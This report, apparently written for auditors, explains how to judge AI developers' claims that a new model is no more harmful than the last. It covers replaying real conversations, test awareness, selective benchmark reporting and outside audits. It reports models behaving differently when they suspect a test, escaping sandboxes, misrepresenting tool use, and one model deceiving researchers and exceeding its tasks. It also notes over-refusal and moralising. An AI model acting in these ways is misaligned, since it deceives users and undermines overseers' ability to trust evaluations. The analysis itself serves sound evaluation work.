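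The harm from answering a request that should have been refused can also change between versions. Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, so a single harmful answer could be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic says this is why it keeps a wide safety margin and still blocks some harmless requests. An auditor who compared only the rates of harmful answers would miss any change in severity. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards), but the value of that finding depends on how thoroughly people searched for one.

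Developers sometimes report that a new model is worse than its predecessor in some ways. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but slightly easier to mislead with harmful standing instructions and slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising replies.

### OpenAI's safe-completions experiment

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a way for a model to refuse less by judging the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. OpenAI had trained its earlier o3 model to refuse requests that seemed malicious. o3 fully answered a question about setting off a pyrotechnic compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

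The new method gives each training answer a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them. A clearly dangerous answer gets zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. A borderline answer that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.45, while a fully safe alternative that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to offer general information or a safer option where o3 would have refused or answered in full.

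Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled one was between two models with the same design and training except for the safety method. The other was between o3 and its successor, GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new safety method but also differed in many other ways. They took about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each with every model, and had another AI model grade the answers. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

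Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| | Refusal-trained (controlled) | Safe-completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

This is much better evidence than a standard set of harmful prompts would give. These prompts came from users and many were borderline, so they probably included a good number of swap-ins. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall, so the lower percentage doesn't come from a rise in the number of unsafe answers.

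The human ratings matter because OpenAI changed its rules along with its training. Its revised policy on illicit behaviour allows general information that models previously had to refuse. The automated graders applied OpenAI's content policy, so they could count an answer as safe even if it broke the old rules. The human reviewers didn't see the policy, and they still rated the new model safer, by 5 points.

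The results do not show a strictly better model. In the controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found a small regression on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which they attribute to failures that are probably less severe. The averages could also hide offsetting changes. A rise from 85% to 90% safe responses on 2,000 prompts could mean that 100 responses became safe and none became unsafe, or that 200 became safe and 100 became unsafe. An auditor would need both models' results on each prompt to tell which happened.

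An auditor should also give little weight to the automated helpfulness scores, because they cover only answers graded safe. If one model answers the hard prompts dangerously, its average excludes those answers. The reviewers' head-to-head choices don't have this problem, and they also favour the new method.

### Replaying real conversations before release

The 9,000 prompts covered sensitive subjects, so they can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate that rate from a random sample of everyday traffic, using a method developed at OpenAI.

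1. The developer takes recent conversations with the old model and removes details that could identify the users.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated grader looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit searches for new ones.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real traffic and checks the forecasts.

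The fifth step is unusual because it turns a safety evaluation into a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving users about tool use.

Replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, gave the right direction for 7 of the 13, about what chance would give. An auditor should therefore be cautious about a claim of "no added harm" that rests on such prompts alone.

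Replay did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better for large changes, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

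Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without these differences. A developer can fix them, and OpenAI says it has since corrected the main one it suspects. Until later forecasts confirm the improvement, an auditor might treat a replayed rate as uncertain by a factor of 2 to 5, the range that covered most forecasts, and allow for an occasional much larger error.

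Work that involves tools is harder to replay. If the old model edited files or contacted a website, the new one may try something different, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original files and records of earlier responses. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

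Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected from volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is useful if no better data are available.

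### What old traffic leaves out

Every replayed conversation began with someone talking to the old model. People learn what a model can do and stop asking for things it refuses or does badly. When a more capable model arrives, they try new things, and criminals may do the same. Similarly, a lender attracts new applicants when people hear that it approves more of them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that past traffic may not match a more capable model's, and warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden jump in capability.

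Suppose replay predicts 10 harmful replies per 100,000 requests, and this is correct for the old kinds of request. After release, new kinds make up a fifth of the traffic, and every 100,000 of these requests lead to 60 harmful replies. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 per 100,000, twice the forecast.

Changes in traffic between successive GPT-5 models had a fairly small effect, but those models belonged to one family and were used for ordinary chat. The sample also left out business customers, outside developers who build on the model, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. New abilities might affect some of these uses most, so a forecast based on chat is a weak guide to them.

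Replay also covers only the next reply. A user who gave up after the old model refused might have continued if the new model had answered. A harmful exchange that takes ten messages to develop won't appear after one. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million either.

A developer can partly address these gaps by writing prompts that test the new abilities or by giving early access to people who will use them. After release, it should report harm separately for kinds of request that were rare before. The overall rate of harm could stay stable because the new requests are still few, even if each is much more dangerous.

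### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently when it appears to recognise that it is being tested. This creates a population shift between test and use, because test cases are more likely than ordinary requests to prompt that recognition. OpenAI says this recognition has already affected the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI adds in its own account of the work that many of its usual evaluations avoid this problem because they also draw on real traffic.

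A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in 27% of its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation, compared with 0.02% in real use. The difference is still very large, and a model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

A new model can look safer than an equally safe old one if it more often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose both models misbehave in 1% of the cases where they suspect a test and in 6% of the cases where they don't. If the old model suspects a test in 20% of the test cases and the new one in 60%, the old model will misbehave in 5% of the test cases and the new one in 3%.

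| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in the test | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.0% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0% |
| Misbehaviour in use, with no suspicion | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The test shows a 40% improvement, but users would notice no difference. If the auditor knew which cases had made the model suspicious, reweighting could correct the result. But some suspicion may not show in what the model writes.

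Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened environment, the model used credentials or files it was not supposed to reach in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

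A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate set of audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a significant choice. Anthropic found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

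The missing estimate could change which model has the lower rate. As a rough calculation, if the same percentages applied in the weakened environment and awareness always prevented the misbehaviour, the rate without awareness would be 3.1% / 0.57 = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% / 0.64 = 5.2% for Opus 5.5. Both assumptions are guesses, and awareness could also make a model more willing to break rules if it treats the situation as unreal. Even so, an auditor shouldn't count a 0.2-point difference as an improvement.

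Test awareness is a much less plausible explanation for the fall from 39%. Even if Mythos 5 had never suspected a test, awareness would have had to prevent the misbehaviour in at least 92% of Mythos 5.2's scenarios, more than twice the share in the audits. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) therefore has good support for its headline as a comparison with Mythos 5, but very little as a comparison with Opus 5.5.

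To measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, a developer could prepare a more realistic and a less realistic version of each scenario and give each model one of them at random. If models misbehave more in the realistic versions, the ordinary test understates misbehaviour. Comparing transcripts in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't would be less reliable, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as how tempting the forbidden action is.

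### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers' own tests can still find serious problems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the New York Times.

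The new model apparently does more than the previous version, but with added harm. The two may be connected, since a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions and fewer people watching when it does. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model's safety will improve along with its abilities just because both improved in the previous version.

The decision is also evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which they did not do for the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. A test deserves more trust if a valuable product has failed it than if every model has passed. But the press accounts don't give the failure rates or the limit the model exceeded, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model has to be before OpenAI rejects it.

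A developer that rejects one model will usually revise it or build another and test again, and repeated testing makes an eventual pass weaker evidence of safety. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of five equally unsafe candidates will pass about 23% of the time. Training a model to correct the behaviour that made it fail a test may also teach it to do well on that test without changing how it acts elsewhere. An auditor should ask how many candidates the developer tried, and ask for results from scenarios that nobody used in revising the model.

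## Which results developers report

A developer that tests several candidates before a release decides which of their results to publish. If it leaves out the weak results, the overall picture can be too favourable even when every published number is accurate. This is survivorship bias, which also affects a lender's records when they omit rejected applicants.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out that most people who choose an AI model rely on the developer's published scores instead of running their own tests. Developers can influence those scores by choosing which model variant to release, which benchmarks (standard tests) to show, which settings and comparison model to use, and which commissioned studies to publish.

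### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model that are all equally good, tests each on its own random set of questions, and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the model's true level plus some luck, and the winner probably had the best luck of the 27. If luck follows a bell curve, the winning score will be about two standard errors above the true level on average. (The standard error is the typical size of the luck in one score.)

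| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Best score on 1,000 questions if the true level is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.9% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 82.5% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 82.8% |

The usual margin of error doesn't allow for this, because it describes one model tested once. Retesting the winner on new questions would probably give a score near 80%.

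### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million contests on Chatbot Arena, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the score of the model they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

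Their paper gives two estimates of the advantage. In the summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the detailed text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Both estimates come from a simulation, so they depend on how much the simulated variants differ. By the arithmetic above, the first implies a typical spread of about 65 points and the second about 27.

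Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, also found an effect about ten times smaller than the paper claimed. Arena added that the difference between the two scores for the identical model was within the margin of error. It also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had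 room for.

Arena is right that luck can explain the 17-point gap. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. But a developer can exploit luck by entering many variants. With a standard error of 11, the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. Arena's own estimate implies a standard error of about 5, which would reduce the excess to about 10 points. A bias of 10 to 20 points therefore fits the evidence from the live site much better than one of 100. A bias of that size can change a model's rank, but a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of contests.

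Some of the gain from testing variants may also be real. Arena points out that the site helps developers identify their best models, and if the variants differ in quality, users get a better product. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard.

Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Willison was disappointed and said the reply skipped a point in the paper. Arena's rule doesn't prevent selection, because a developer can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release.

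Arena later said it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. This would reduce the bias but might not remove it. If Arena combined those 2,000 votes with 2,000 from the private test, half the bias would remain. A fixed benchmark receives no new votes, so the bias remains until someone runs another test.

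The Llama 4 entry had a separate problem. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. An auditor should therefore check that every reported score comes from the model on sale.

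### When variants make the same mistakes

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing 27 of them gives a developer fewer than 27 independent chances at a lucky score. If the chance errors in any two variants' scores have correlation ρ, the excess is the table's figure multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of small Qwen models. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample, and 0.92 when they treated the subjects in one of the tests as a random sample. For 27 equally good variants, the excess would fall from 2.0 standard errors to about 1.5 with the lower correlation, or 0.6 with the higher one. An auditor who wants to know how the model would do on new subjects should use the higher correlation.

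Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many would make a published lead unconvincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on fixed tests, the third-placed model's lead over the fourth would no longer be convincing if its developer had tried three or more variants. A larger lead, of 3.01 standard errors, remained convincing after every adjustment they showed.

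Most leads on that leaderboard were too small for hidden variants to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other. In 391 of them, luck could explain the lead even if the developer had tested only one model. An auditor should check the ordinary margin of error before asking about hidden variants.

### Discounting a reported gain

An auditor who knows what gains are usually like can apply a more general discount, which statisticians call shrinkage:

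estimated true gain = reported gain × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance describes how much true gains vary between releases, and the error variance describes how much luck affects the reported gain. Suppose a developer reports a gain of 4 points. Before seeing the result, the auditor expected no gain on average, with a spread of 2 points. The standard error is also 2 points, so both variances are 2² = 4. The estimate of the true gain is then 4 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 2 points, and there is still about an 8% chance that the new model is no better than the old one.

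The estimate depends on the prior. If earlier releases gained 2 points on average, the auditor should shrink only the part of the reported gain above 2, which gives an estimate of 3. If a larger test cuts the standard error to 1 point, the estimate under the original prior is 3.2. The prior should come from gains that outsiders measured in earlier releases, because the gains developers announced may already include the bias the auditor is trying to remove.

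An auditor shouldn't subtract the full selection excess and then apply full shrinkage, because that corrects for the same luck twice. Suppose a developer tests 10 variants whose true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The scores will have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) = 2.8 points, so the best score will average about 4.4 points. Half of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality, so shrinking the best score by half gives the winner's average true gain, about 2.2 points. If the auditor first subtracted 1.5 standard errors (3 points) and then halved the rest, the estimate would be only 0.7 points.

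If the variants are equally good, the auditor should subtract the excess but then shrink the result less, because the best of 10 scores varies by about 1.2 points from one batch to another, compared with 2 points for a single score. Subtracting the excess reduces a reported gain of 4 points to 1. Shrinking that result using the 1.2-point error gives about 0.7, while using the 2-point error would give 0.5.

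### SWE-bench Verified and answers seen in training

These corrections account for luck, but they don't help if a model has seen the answers, which can inflate every variant's score in the same way.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automated tests check it. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen an older set of problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had one of its models question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

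Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name fails. A model that has memorized the original fix can still pass. Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a model not trained on the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

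Exposure to test answers can bias a comparison between versions even if both have seen some of them. The newer model has often trained on more recent data, which may include more copies of the problems and their solutions. Suppose both models can solve 350 of the 500 problems unaided, but the new one remembers the answers to 30 more of the other 150 than the old one does. The new model will score 6 percentage points higher without being better at programming.

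### Benchmarks that appear and disappear

A developer can give an impression of steady progress by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the developer runs both on 20 benchmarks where luck typically shifts the difference by 2 points. About 10 will show a gain, averaging 1.6 points. If the developer reports only those, the new model will appear better on every benchmark in the announcement.

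*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded which benchmarks 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and more than half of those 36 dated from 2025.

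None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. The announcements could therefore support a claim that a model does more, but not that it causes no added harm. Baack and colleagues did not study system cards, the longer technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests.

Developers also drop benchmarks between releases. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers reported no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on either MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a mathematics test. The strongest models had come close to the maximum on both, which is a good reason to drop the tests. The paper adds that cost or marketing strategy could also explain an omission.

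### How one headline score hides failures

A developer also chooses how to summarise a test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each.

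If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The measured figure is higher because mistakes tend to recur on the same questions. Users may learn to avoid a mistake that a model always makes, but they can't predict one that it makes occasionally. Across the 18 models, constant and occasional mistakes each accounted for about half of the shortfall on the strict measure.

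The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Refusals, which count as failures, account for about 4 points of the larger gap.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% doesn't apply to easy questions. Individual people answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time, so the best models compare well with one person on one try. But a business that runs an automated task thousands of times needs to know how often the model gets it right every time. An auditor should ask for that figure for both the old and new systems.

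### Settings and comparison models

A model's score can vary widely with how much reasoning the tester allows. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. A developer that tested an old model at low effort and a new one at high effort could report a large gain even if the models were identical.

The software around a model also affects its scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it made a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools and limits it gives models. When it retested existing models, scores rose significantly.

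Leaving out a few tasks probably matters less on this benchmark than reasoning effort or software, so an auditor should ask about those first. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. It calculates that leaving out the same 16 would change another tester's score for GPT-5 Mini only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

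A weak comparison model can also inflate a gain, so it matters that Upstart itself built the "traditional" model in its comparison. For an AI model, the fairest comparison is usually with the version customers use now, at the best settings available to them.

### What system cards omit

System cards often contain the evidence that announcements leave out. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish safety figures and that six compare them across versions. But it found no public way to confirm that the figures apply to the model customers receive. Google's cloud service, for instance, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version, so the model behind that name can change.

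The safety tests can also be narrow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked at which of 56 benchmarks developers used in major releases between April 2025 and March 2026. When developers tested for social bias, they used either a question set called BBQ alone or BBQ and one other measure. Some cards barely describe the tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with certain weapons, but gave no details of its methods or their scope.

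A developer can also publish an unfavourable result where few people will notice it. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, says in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card reports several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In one test by a British government institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Simula also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data. It found similar weaknesses in cards from OpenAI and Google, but said Anthropic still disclosed more than they did about test material in training data.

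Disclosure doesn't always improve from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared what developers disclosed about the training of successive models. Across 24 comparisons, developers began disclosing 28 items and stopped disclosing 38. An overall score can hide these changes, just as average accuracy hides negative flips. The second and third versions of the open model OLMo both scored 17 out of 24, although its developer had added three items and dropped three others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

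### Studies that a company pays for

A company that commissions research may be able to decide whether to publish it. Suppose two products are equally good, so that each study has an even chance of favouring the sponsor's. If the sponsor commissions four independent studies, there is a 94% chance that at least one will favour its product. If it publishes only a favourable one, that study may be entirely honest, but readers will have no reason to suspect that the others exist.

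In the dispute over mortgage scores, both companies publicised studies that favoured their own products, but readers can't tell whether either had commissioned other studies. An auditor should ask a company for a list of every study it paid for, and ask whether the researchers were free to publish whatever they found.

Sponsors can also fund the test itself. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in late 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, kept the partnership secret until o3's release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Readers therefore had to trust OpenAI more than they realised, though this doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong.

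Readers shouldn't discount every sponsored result by the same amount, because a result that goes against the sponsor's interest is less likely to reflect biased selection. For example, Google's researchers published Humanity's First Exam even though OpenAI's models took the top two places on the strict measure.

### Good reasons to omit a result

Developers can't report every result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project to standardise how people report test results, covers 635 benchmarks, and a system card that included all of them would be very hard to use. OpenAI also had a good reason to drop SWE-bench Verified, because a higher score no longer showed that a model was better at programming.

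Some evidence suggests that selective reporting doesn't greatly distort the overall picture of models' abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of those abilities from benchmarks that developers seemed to have optimised for with estimates from other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant differences. That counts against large, widespread distortion, but the comparison could miss a small effect or a misleading selection of results in one release.

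An auditor can judge an omission by asking when the developer decided on it. A decision made before testing the new model is much less suspicious than one made after a disappointing score. If the developer replaces a benchmark, it can report the old and new models on both the old and new benchmarks once, so readers can see whether the change affects the conclusion.

A benchmark on which models score near the maximum can still reveal a decline in performance. If the old model refuses 99% of a set of clearly harmful requests, the new one can hardly do better, but a fall to 90% would be important. Developers can reasonably leave such tests out of their announcements, but they should keep running them and publish the results in the system card.

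### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers often publish their plans before a trial, as those running the Swedish breast screening trial did. An AI developer could do the same by filing a dated plan before its final tests. In the plan, the developer would identify the exact model and state how many variants it had tried. It would also list the tests, settings and comparison model, and set a non-inferiority margin for each important harm. The developer would then publish every result and explain any changes to the plan.

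If the auditor knew how many variants there had been, it could estimate the selection excess instead of guessing. It could also see when results were missing. If a developer registered 20 safety tests and published 14, the auditor could calculate worst-case bounds by assuming that the other six went badly.

Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena. They want the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The best of three equally good variants scores about 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. The limit would help less if a developer could test one batch after another, so the site would still need to publish all the scores.

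Registering tests in advance doesn't stop a developer from running them privately first and registering only those it expects its model to pass. Registration also can't fix a faulty test or undo a model's training on the answers. Keeping questions secret helps keep them out of training data, which is why Google has withheld 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam. Plans for testing dangerous abilities may contain details that would help attackers, so a developer might file those plans with a trusted outside body instead of publishing them.

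Developers should still be free to add tests when they notice an unexpected problem. They would only need to label the added tests, so that readers know which ones developers chose after seeing how the model behaved.

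## Outside audits and the rules for accepting a claim

A registered test plan is most useful if someone outside the company can compare it with what the company did. Outside reviewers can seldom do this because AI companies decide what reviewers may see. Reviewers also need a definition of "no worse", and the existing definitions leave developers a lot of freedom.

### What outside reviewers can see

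*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes third-party testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had more, usually under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of that work. Companies also frequently updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

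| Level | What the auditors get | What they still can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, query access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months, partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in anything they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
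| 3 (high) | Years, full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks of hardware and records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

When the paper appeared in January 2026, only level 1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

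For a claim of no added harm, the difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. If the company reports that it tried three variants of a model, the auditor can't rule out that it tried 27. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for signs that the company selected favourable results, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use.

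Even a thorough audit can miss risks outside its scope. A company may later relax a filter or give the model a new tool, and it may run a riskier model internally that the auditors never examined. For instance, an audit of Fable 5 done before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology classifier would not cover the requests that the model began answering after the change.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or could sell audits, so they have an interest in more auditing. This is a stronger reason to be cautious about their recommendations on how much auditing companies should buy than to doubt their account of what an auditor can learn from each kind of access.

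### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It agreed with both conclusions but found weaknesses in the evidence for them.

One argument concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report. According to the full review, it also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026), but it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

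METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model. An auditor who has to decide before a release should therefore expect to be less certain than METR was.

Anthropic's other argument was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. METR criticised the sample size, framing and answer options of a survey about how people used the model, which was part of the evidence. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", assuming a favourable result it had not observed.

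METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. Readers who learn only that METR agreed could easily conclude that Anthropic's method was sound. But a weak method could produce the same reassuring result for the next model even if that model were dangerous.

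METR published reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, and recommended that readers use the reviews of the originals. Those let readers see what the company had claimed before outsiders criticised it. But such reviews remain optional. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

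### Grading the written rules

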